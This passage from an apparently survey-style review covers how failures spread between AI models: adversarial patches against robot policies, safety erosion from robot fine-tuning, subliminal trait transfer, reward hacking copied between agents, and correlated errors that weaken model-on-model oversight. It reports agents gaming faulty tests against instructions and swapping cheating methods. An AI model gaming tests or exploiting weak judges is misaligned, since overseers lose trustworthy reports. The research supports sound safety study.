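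Failures can transfer at a high rate between networks that don't share weights. On CIFAR-10, images altered to mislead one ResNet-56 also misled another, independently trained ResNet-56 86% of the time. The two networks had the same design and training data, so the result cannot show how much each contributed to the transfer.

Other studies agree that a network's family matters but disagree about how much. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) also found good transfer between networks of similar structure. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) altered the images differently and found that the altered images could transfer between very different architectures. Low transfer in one experiment can therefore result from how the researchers altered the images. In one configuration reported in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data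 Manifolds* (2026), images altered to mislead a ResNet-50 also misled six other convolutional networks 22% of the time on average (ranging from 13% to 38%) and three Transformers 8% of the time.

Some of these effects may not come from a shared weakness. *Vision Transformers* (2025) found that image patches designed to mislead convolutional object detectors also disrupted Vision Transformers, but did not compare them with patches of random noise, which can also cause errors simply by covering part of the picture.

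### Weaknesses that pass from a vision-language model to a robot

Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, included that control. They designed patches to disrupt various VLMs and then placed them in the camera view of OpenVLA, a robot policy built on the VLM Prismatic-7B. OpenVLA's average success on the simulated LIBERO tasks was:

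| Patch in the camera view | Relation of that VLM to OpenVLA | Success |
|---|---|---:|
| None | – | 68.8% |
| Random noise | – | 49.0% |
| Designed on PaliGemma-3B | Different language model and image encoder | 48.7% |
| Designed on LLaVA-1.5-7B | Related language model, different image encoder | 43.8% |
| Designed on Prismatic-7B | Parent model | 33.2% |

PaliGemma and OpenVLA are both built from Transformers, yet the patch designed on PaliGemma harmed OpenVLA no more than noise did. Sharing a broad design was therefore not enough to transfer the weakness. Shared weights are the most likely reason the patch designed on OpenVLA's parent model worked best, though the VLMs also differ in architectural details and training data.

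A robot policy doesn't always share the weaknesses of the model it was built on. π0.5 is built on PaliGemma, but patches designed on PaliGemma lowered its success rate only from 96.6% to 93.6%, while random noise lowered it to 94.6%. Pang and colleagues suggest this is because robot training changed PaliGemma's weights a great deal and because π0.5's repeated passes through the action expert smooth out disturbances. OpenVLA and π0.5 differ in both respects, so comparing them cannot show which matters more. The tests used simulations and recorded images, not physical robots.

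### What robot training keeps of a model's caution

Robot training may also erase useful things a VLM has learned. *Actions as Language* (2025) warns that motor commands differ so much from a VLM's original training data that developers often retrain all its parameters, which can overwrite its general knowledge. To avoid this, the paper proposes describing the robot's movements in ordinary words. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that safety training can suffer in a similar way.

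In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether robot policies distinguish safe tasks from dangerous ones that need the same movements, such as inserting an object into a harmless slot versus a power socket. They fine-tuned four vision-language-action models (VLAs) using only safe demonstrations. As the policies got better at the safe tasks, they also completed the dangerous versions more often. On a real robot arm, π0 succeeded at 46.0% of safe attempts and 39.6% of dangerous ones.

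Adding refusal demonstrations to the training data reduced dangerous completions to 0.4%. But the policies relied partly on superficial cues and had trouble when the safe and dangerous versions looked or sounded alike. Chen and colleagues did not compare the policies with their original VLMs, so the results do not show that robot training removed an existing safeguard. The VLMs may never have had one that applied to physical actions.

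A robot may also recognize danger without changing what it does. *Beyond Behaviour* (2026) gave VLAs videos of household hazards and the instruction "complete the household task." Activity in their vision and language parts changed more sharply as harm became visible, but controlling for movement and changes in appearance removed about two thirds of this effect. In a related test, two of the policies, GR00T N1.7 and VLA-JEPA, still tended to move towards the danger.

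People can also manipulate models that control robots into accepting harmful instructions. *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) provides a standard test to measure this risk.

### Traits passed through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can acquire a trait from data that seem unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. In the basic experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on those numbers. When asked about its favourite animal, the student may choose cats. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely required the teacher and student to start from the same base model.

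A short calculation shows why shared starting weights help. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small amount Δ. For any input, their outputs then differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how each output responds to each parameter. A training step that reduces half the squared difference moves the student's parameters by

η JᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. The dot product of this movement with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which cannot be negative. Imitating the teacher on numbers therefore tends to move the student's parameters towards the teacher's, and can bring the liking for cats with them. If the models started from different weights, the same change to a parameter could have a completely different effect in each.

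*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two student models on the same million number sequences, generated by a Qwen2.5-7B model that favoured cats. The Qwen2.5-7B student then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama-3.1-8B student named cats in only a few per cent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and another model, OLMo, in either direction.

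Skills can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that was good at counting letters answered general instructions, and a student model trained on those answers. The student counted letters better than a control student, which scored 26.6%, but far worse than the teacher, which scored 97.6%. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, about the same as its control's 9.3%.

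Whether shared starting weights are strictly necessary is a separate question. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small Pythia language models, all with the same architecture, to vary the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data. They counted the runs in which the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did:

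| What the teacher and student shared | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting weights and data order | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the bottom row shows more transfer than chance would produce, so transfer does not require shared starting weights. It also occurred between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. But transfer was much weaker without shared starting weights, even though all the Pythia models in the table had the same design.

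Results differ when students learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from its finished text. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears then passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and that sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. The probabilities carry more direct information than the text because they cover animal names even when the text contains none. Removing the names from the training signal sharply reduced transfer in the versions tested.

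The fine-tuning method matters less to subliminal learning than some researchers thought. Tang and colleagues observed the effect even when they trained every parameter, whereas *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the whole network.

These experiments are evidence against the idea that a shared architecture alone carries failures from one system to another. Models with identical architectures differed greatly in how much they acquired, and traits sometimes passed between models with different architectures. Every transfer also required the student model to train on the teacher's output. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) extends this research beyond text, which could matter for developers who train vision or robot models on data generated by other models.

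### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also copy a fault without training, by reading one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with 20,111 agents, on reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade getting around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

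Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a shared file that showed their teammates' earlier code and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this increase to a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

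Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one still cheated. In another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered cheating from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives agents permission and a working method, while a rejected cheat still shows them the method. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. With a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% when it was labelled accepted.

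The habit sometimes carried over to new problems. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the shared file was now empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty file. Most of the difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes. The models' weights never changed, so the habit depended on the text in the conversation.

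Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Other OpenAI models and two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, so cheating can spread this way between models with different weights. The models do not seem to need a shared design either, because any agent that can read and write code could copy a cheat, but Vaid did not test a model without attention. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Hu and colleagues, whom Vaid cites, found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5,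 so which models copy cheats most may depend on the task.

Cheating has also spread outside these controlled tests. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs with a shared library. The system automatically added every accepted proof to the library, so agents looking for useful techniques found fraudulent proofs there. In another incident, agents used a message board to exchange ways to cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that they probably would not have found the board unless they were already exploring how to cheat. It is harder to tell how much of the cheating was copied in these cases than in Vaid's experiments.

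### What a clean test would hold fixed

Researchers could test whether a failure comes from a shared design by training networks that differ only in how they mix information across tokens. They would use the same data and several sets of random starting weights for each design, and no network would be trained on another's output or receive it as input. They would also compare the networks at similar accuracy, since a weaker network may fail more often for unrelated reasons. The gated-attention experiment came close to this test for attention sinks.

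A test of inherited weaknesses could start with two VLMs that have the same architecture and pretraining data but different random starting weights. Researchers would turn each into a robot policy using identical robot training, then test both policies against adversarial patches designed on each VLM and against patches of random noise. If a patch did more harm than noise only to the policy built on its own VLM, that policy probably inherited the weakness through the VLM's weights. If the patch harmed both policies equally, the shared architecture or pretraining data would be responsible. A third VLM with the same architecture but different pretraining data could help determine which.

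## Measurements of how similar different models and their errors are

Researchers can also compare finished models without retraining or altering them. Strong models often make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them, but these comparisons seldom show why.

### Nearest neighbours in two models

A network turns each input into a vector, called its representation of that input. Researchers can compare two networks by checking whether inputs with similar vectors in one network also have similar vectors in the other. Comparing the two networks' vectors entry by entry is meaningless, because the vectors can differ in length and their entries come in no particular order.

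One method finds each input's k nearest neighbours in both networks and counts how many appear on both lists. Suppose an image model and a text model process captioned photographs, with k set to 2. In the image model, the photograph of an eagle lies closest to those of a gull and an aeroplane. In the text model, the eagle's caption lies closest to the captions for the gull and an owl. One of the two neighbours matches, so the eagle scores 0.5. The overlap between the models is the average score over all the photographs. Identical lists would give 1, and unrelated models would score about k/n for n photographs, which is about 0.01 when k is 10 and n is 1,024.

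Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, applied this measure to 78 vision models that differed in architecture, training objective and data. Models that did well on many vision tasks resembled one another more than weaker models did. They then used Wikipedia images and their captions to compare vision models with language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it overlapped with the vision models.

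Huh and colleagues propose that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They argue that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and that larger networks are more likely to find those that work for many. They also prove that certain contrastive methods learn the same similarities from two kinds of data if each kind records everything about the underlying events, which captions do not. The highest overlap they found between a vision model and a language model was 0.16, and they leave open whether that is strong or weak. They had not seen the same convergence in robotics, where training data are scarcer and less varied.

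### Broad categories and fine detail

*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also found convergence across a broad range of vision and language models, but later research has narrowed the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that making networks deeper or wider can by itself raise similarity scores. When the researchers corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly shuffled data, convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. The overlap of nearest neighbours remained, meaning that the networks still placed the same inputs close together, though at different distances.

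The measured overlap also depends on the size of the collection. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reported an overlap of 0.135 between a vision model and a language model with 1,024 items and 10 neighbours. With 15 million items, it fell to 0.008. Pairs of vision models or pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbours may be whatever other vehicles are there. Among millions of items, they may be cars in the same pose for the vision model and captions about the same make for the language model.

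When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow to 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed stable. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. They also found that overlap stopped rising among recent language models, even as those models improved on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

That second finding depends partly on the captions. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann et al., 2026) compared 21 language models with a recent vision model. The correlation between a language model's MMLU score and its overlap with the vision model was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on careful, detailed ones. It was still 0.59 after the researchers shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so how clean the captions are seems to matter more than how long they are.

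With better captions, the overlap between separately trained vision and language models exceeded 0.3. This was more than the overlap between CLIP's image and text encoders, which OpenAI trained to match, but well below the figure of about 0.5 that Herbst and colleagues found for two models of the same kind of data. They compared each item's 10 nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, so they measured the broad structure that Koepke and colleagues agree is shared. All the vision models were Vision Transformers, so the shared Transformer design may have contributed to the overlap.

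Training objectives may matter more than size. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports that a 109-million-parameter text encoder, trained with an objective other than next-token prediction, matched vision models better than language models 660 times its size did.

### Features in Transformers and Mamba

Comparing different architectures trained on the same text is a better test of design. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compares Pythia, a Transformer, with Mamba, a recurrent network. Both models have fewer than 200 million parameters and were trained on the Pile, a public text collection.

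The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that express each vector as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned set. These patterns, called features, often respond to something recognizable, such as digits or a particular word ending. For each Pythia feature, the researchers found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly over a million tokens. These best matches had an average correlation of 0.74. The average was 0.76 between two Pythia models trained with different random seeds, and only 0.81 between two separate analyses of the same Pythia model. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing the seed did.

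The search slightly favoured Mamba because it has twice as many layers and so offered twice as many candidate features. But Wang and colleagues report that searching in the other direction supports the same conclusion. The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to single tokens, and more complex features matched less well.

The two networks also continue repeated text in similar ways. If "Ana Silva" appears early in a text and "Ana" appears again, both have internal mechanisms that raise the probability of "Silva". Unlike the other network, Mamba often stores a token's information one position after the token.

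Other studies reach different conclusions about how far the similarity extends. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, 2026) found no systematic difference between the features of small Mamba and Pythia models. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that similarity between features was high in activity (0.78) but low in function (0.23), and that only 5% of features could be transferred between the architectures. Two features can therefore be active on the same words while the networks use them differently.

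Behaviour during training also suggests that shared data makes models similar. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) trained Pythia and two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV, on the same web text with six random seeds each, and found that their behaviour went through consistent phases. Similar representations therefore do not require a shared design, at least in small language models.

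### How often models make the same mistake

Whether models make the same errors matters more to users than whether they are similar internally. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

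On the larger leaderboard, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than otherwise comparable pairs, and models with the same base architecture did so 7.6 points more often. Models with the same architecture mostly belonged to the same model family, so the second figure also reflects shared weights and data. On the smaller leaderboard, accuracy mattered more. The study estimates that two models from different companies, both one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree on about 74% of their shared errors, compared with 60% for an average pair.

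Some models may have undisclosed connections. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Newer studies find that errors remain correlated across companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts of real events, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared rough numerical estimates. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, used questions with answers that a program could check:

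| Models | Task | Average error correlation |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Judging responses | 0.56 |
| Three Gemini models | Judging responses | 0.42 |
| Five small open models | Judging responses | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | Forecasting | 0.77 |
| Fifteen small models | Numerical estimates | 0.59 |
| Fifteen models from nine families | General and mathematical questions | 0.46 |

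The tasks and statistics differ between rows, so only the first three are directly comparable. In Chen's data, models from the same family had a correlation of 0.53 and models from different families 0.46, so choosing another company's model lowered the correlation only slightly. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports an exception, in which the errors of Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks had a correlation of 0.12, while those of a group of other models averaged 0.90.

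Some of this correlation can arise without any shared misconception, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models always answer the same 90% of questions correctly, and each independently misses half of the rest. Each model then fails on 5% of all questions and both fail on 2.5%, which gives a correlation of 0.47. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement can almost vanish when researchers choose a different baseline or a different set of models and questions. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, and the correlation among leading models hardly changed on their main dataset. However, they measured difficulty by how the small open models performed, which may not identify what is hard for stronger models. Mistakes in the answer key can also make models appear wrong on the same questions.

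Comparable figures for robots are hard to find. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) reports that every policy tested tended to get stuck repeating movements and had trouble keeping a stable grip, while the ability to recover varied greatly between architectures. Policies can share these kinds of failure without failing on the same attempts, and the paper doesn't report how correlated their errors were.

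### Family, architecture and accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of agreement that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would choose the same option 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 65.3% of the time. If they actually agree 80% of the time, κ is (0.8 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. The full version of κ uses the probability each model gives to every option.

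Across 130 language models, κ rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers. The trend was steeper for models trained to follow instructions, possibly because developers use similar instruction data.

Goel and colleagues also compared a Mamba model with a Transformer from the same family, Falcon3, and with two Transformers from other families:

| Pair | κ before instruction training | κ after |
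|---|---:|---:|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon Transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon Transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

Goel and colleagues suggest that architecture may affect similarity less than training data and fine-tuning do, since the Falcon Transformer and Falcon Mamba are fairly similar despite their different architectures. Their figures also suggest that architecture has some effect, because the Falcon Transformer is more than twice as similar to Llama and Mistral as Falcon Mamba is. But the two Falcon models may differ in accuracy or training data, so the comparison does not isolate either cause.

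Nearly all the other models in these error studies are Transformers trained on overlapping web text, so researchers cannot separate the effects of architecture from those of data. Comparing answers question by question across the small models in which Merrill and colleagues changed only the architecture would be a better test.

### When one model checks another

Suppose two systems each fail with probability p, and their failures have correlation r. The probability that both fail is

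p² + r p(1 − p)

If two models each fail 5% of the time (p = 0.05), both fail 0.25% of the time when their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0) and 3.1% of the time when r = 0.6. The formula comes close to what Hossain and colleagues measured. Their three leading judges erred about 8% of the time, with a correlation of 0.56. For those values, the formula gives a rate of shared errors between two judges that is 7.4 times the rate for independent judges, and the measured figure was 7.7 times.

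Suppose a second model checks the first by solving each task itself, and each is wrong 5% of the time. When the first model is wrong, the checker would be right 95% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 38% of the time if their errors had a correlation of r = 0.6. When both are wrong, different answers would still expose the error, but models often give the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

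Similarity between models also affects how they grade each other's answers. Goel and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B to grade free-text answers without an answer key. It accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% to 41%. All nine judge models in the study favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

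Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. For n judges with average error correlation r, the equivalent number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

Hossain and colleagues' main panel had ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each. Their correlation was 0.21, so they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups made different errors. Yet on the main dataset, this mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Adding different judges helps only if they are accurate enough. On Colombian law, a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4%.

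Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model fails. Chen gave 67 models from 21 providers a set of mathematics problems, and all the models failed on 5.2% of them, compared with about 2% predicted from the pairwise correlations. The 5.2% estimate rests on just 17 problems, but no vote or choice among the models' answers could have solved those problems.

### Algorithmic monoculture

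In an algorithmic monoculture, one algorithm makes all the decisions of a certain type, such as which job applicants get interviews. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than separate, less precise judgements would, because the shared rule's errors are correlated.

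Correlated models can have a similar effect even when firms choose different ones. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job, each interviewing the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3% would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. But random ranking is an unrealistic baseline, since competent recruiters would also agree that some applicants were unsuitable.

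Monoculture has defenders, including one of the researchers who formalized the concern. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that several common objections fail and that the others are not decisive. They doubt that monoculture makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere. Peng and Garg, whom Kim and colleagues cite, argue that applicants can benefit on average, because firms still hire about as many people and those who get offers have more employers to choose from. But results also vary more between applicants, so some face greater risk.

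Systems that share a design can also share repairs, whereas unrelated designs would each need a separate fix. For example, any team training a model with softmax attention can use the gate that removes attention sinks. Repairs to shared weights spread less easily. If a developer corrects a flaw in a base model, robot policies already built on it keep the old weights until their own developers retrain or replace those policies.
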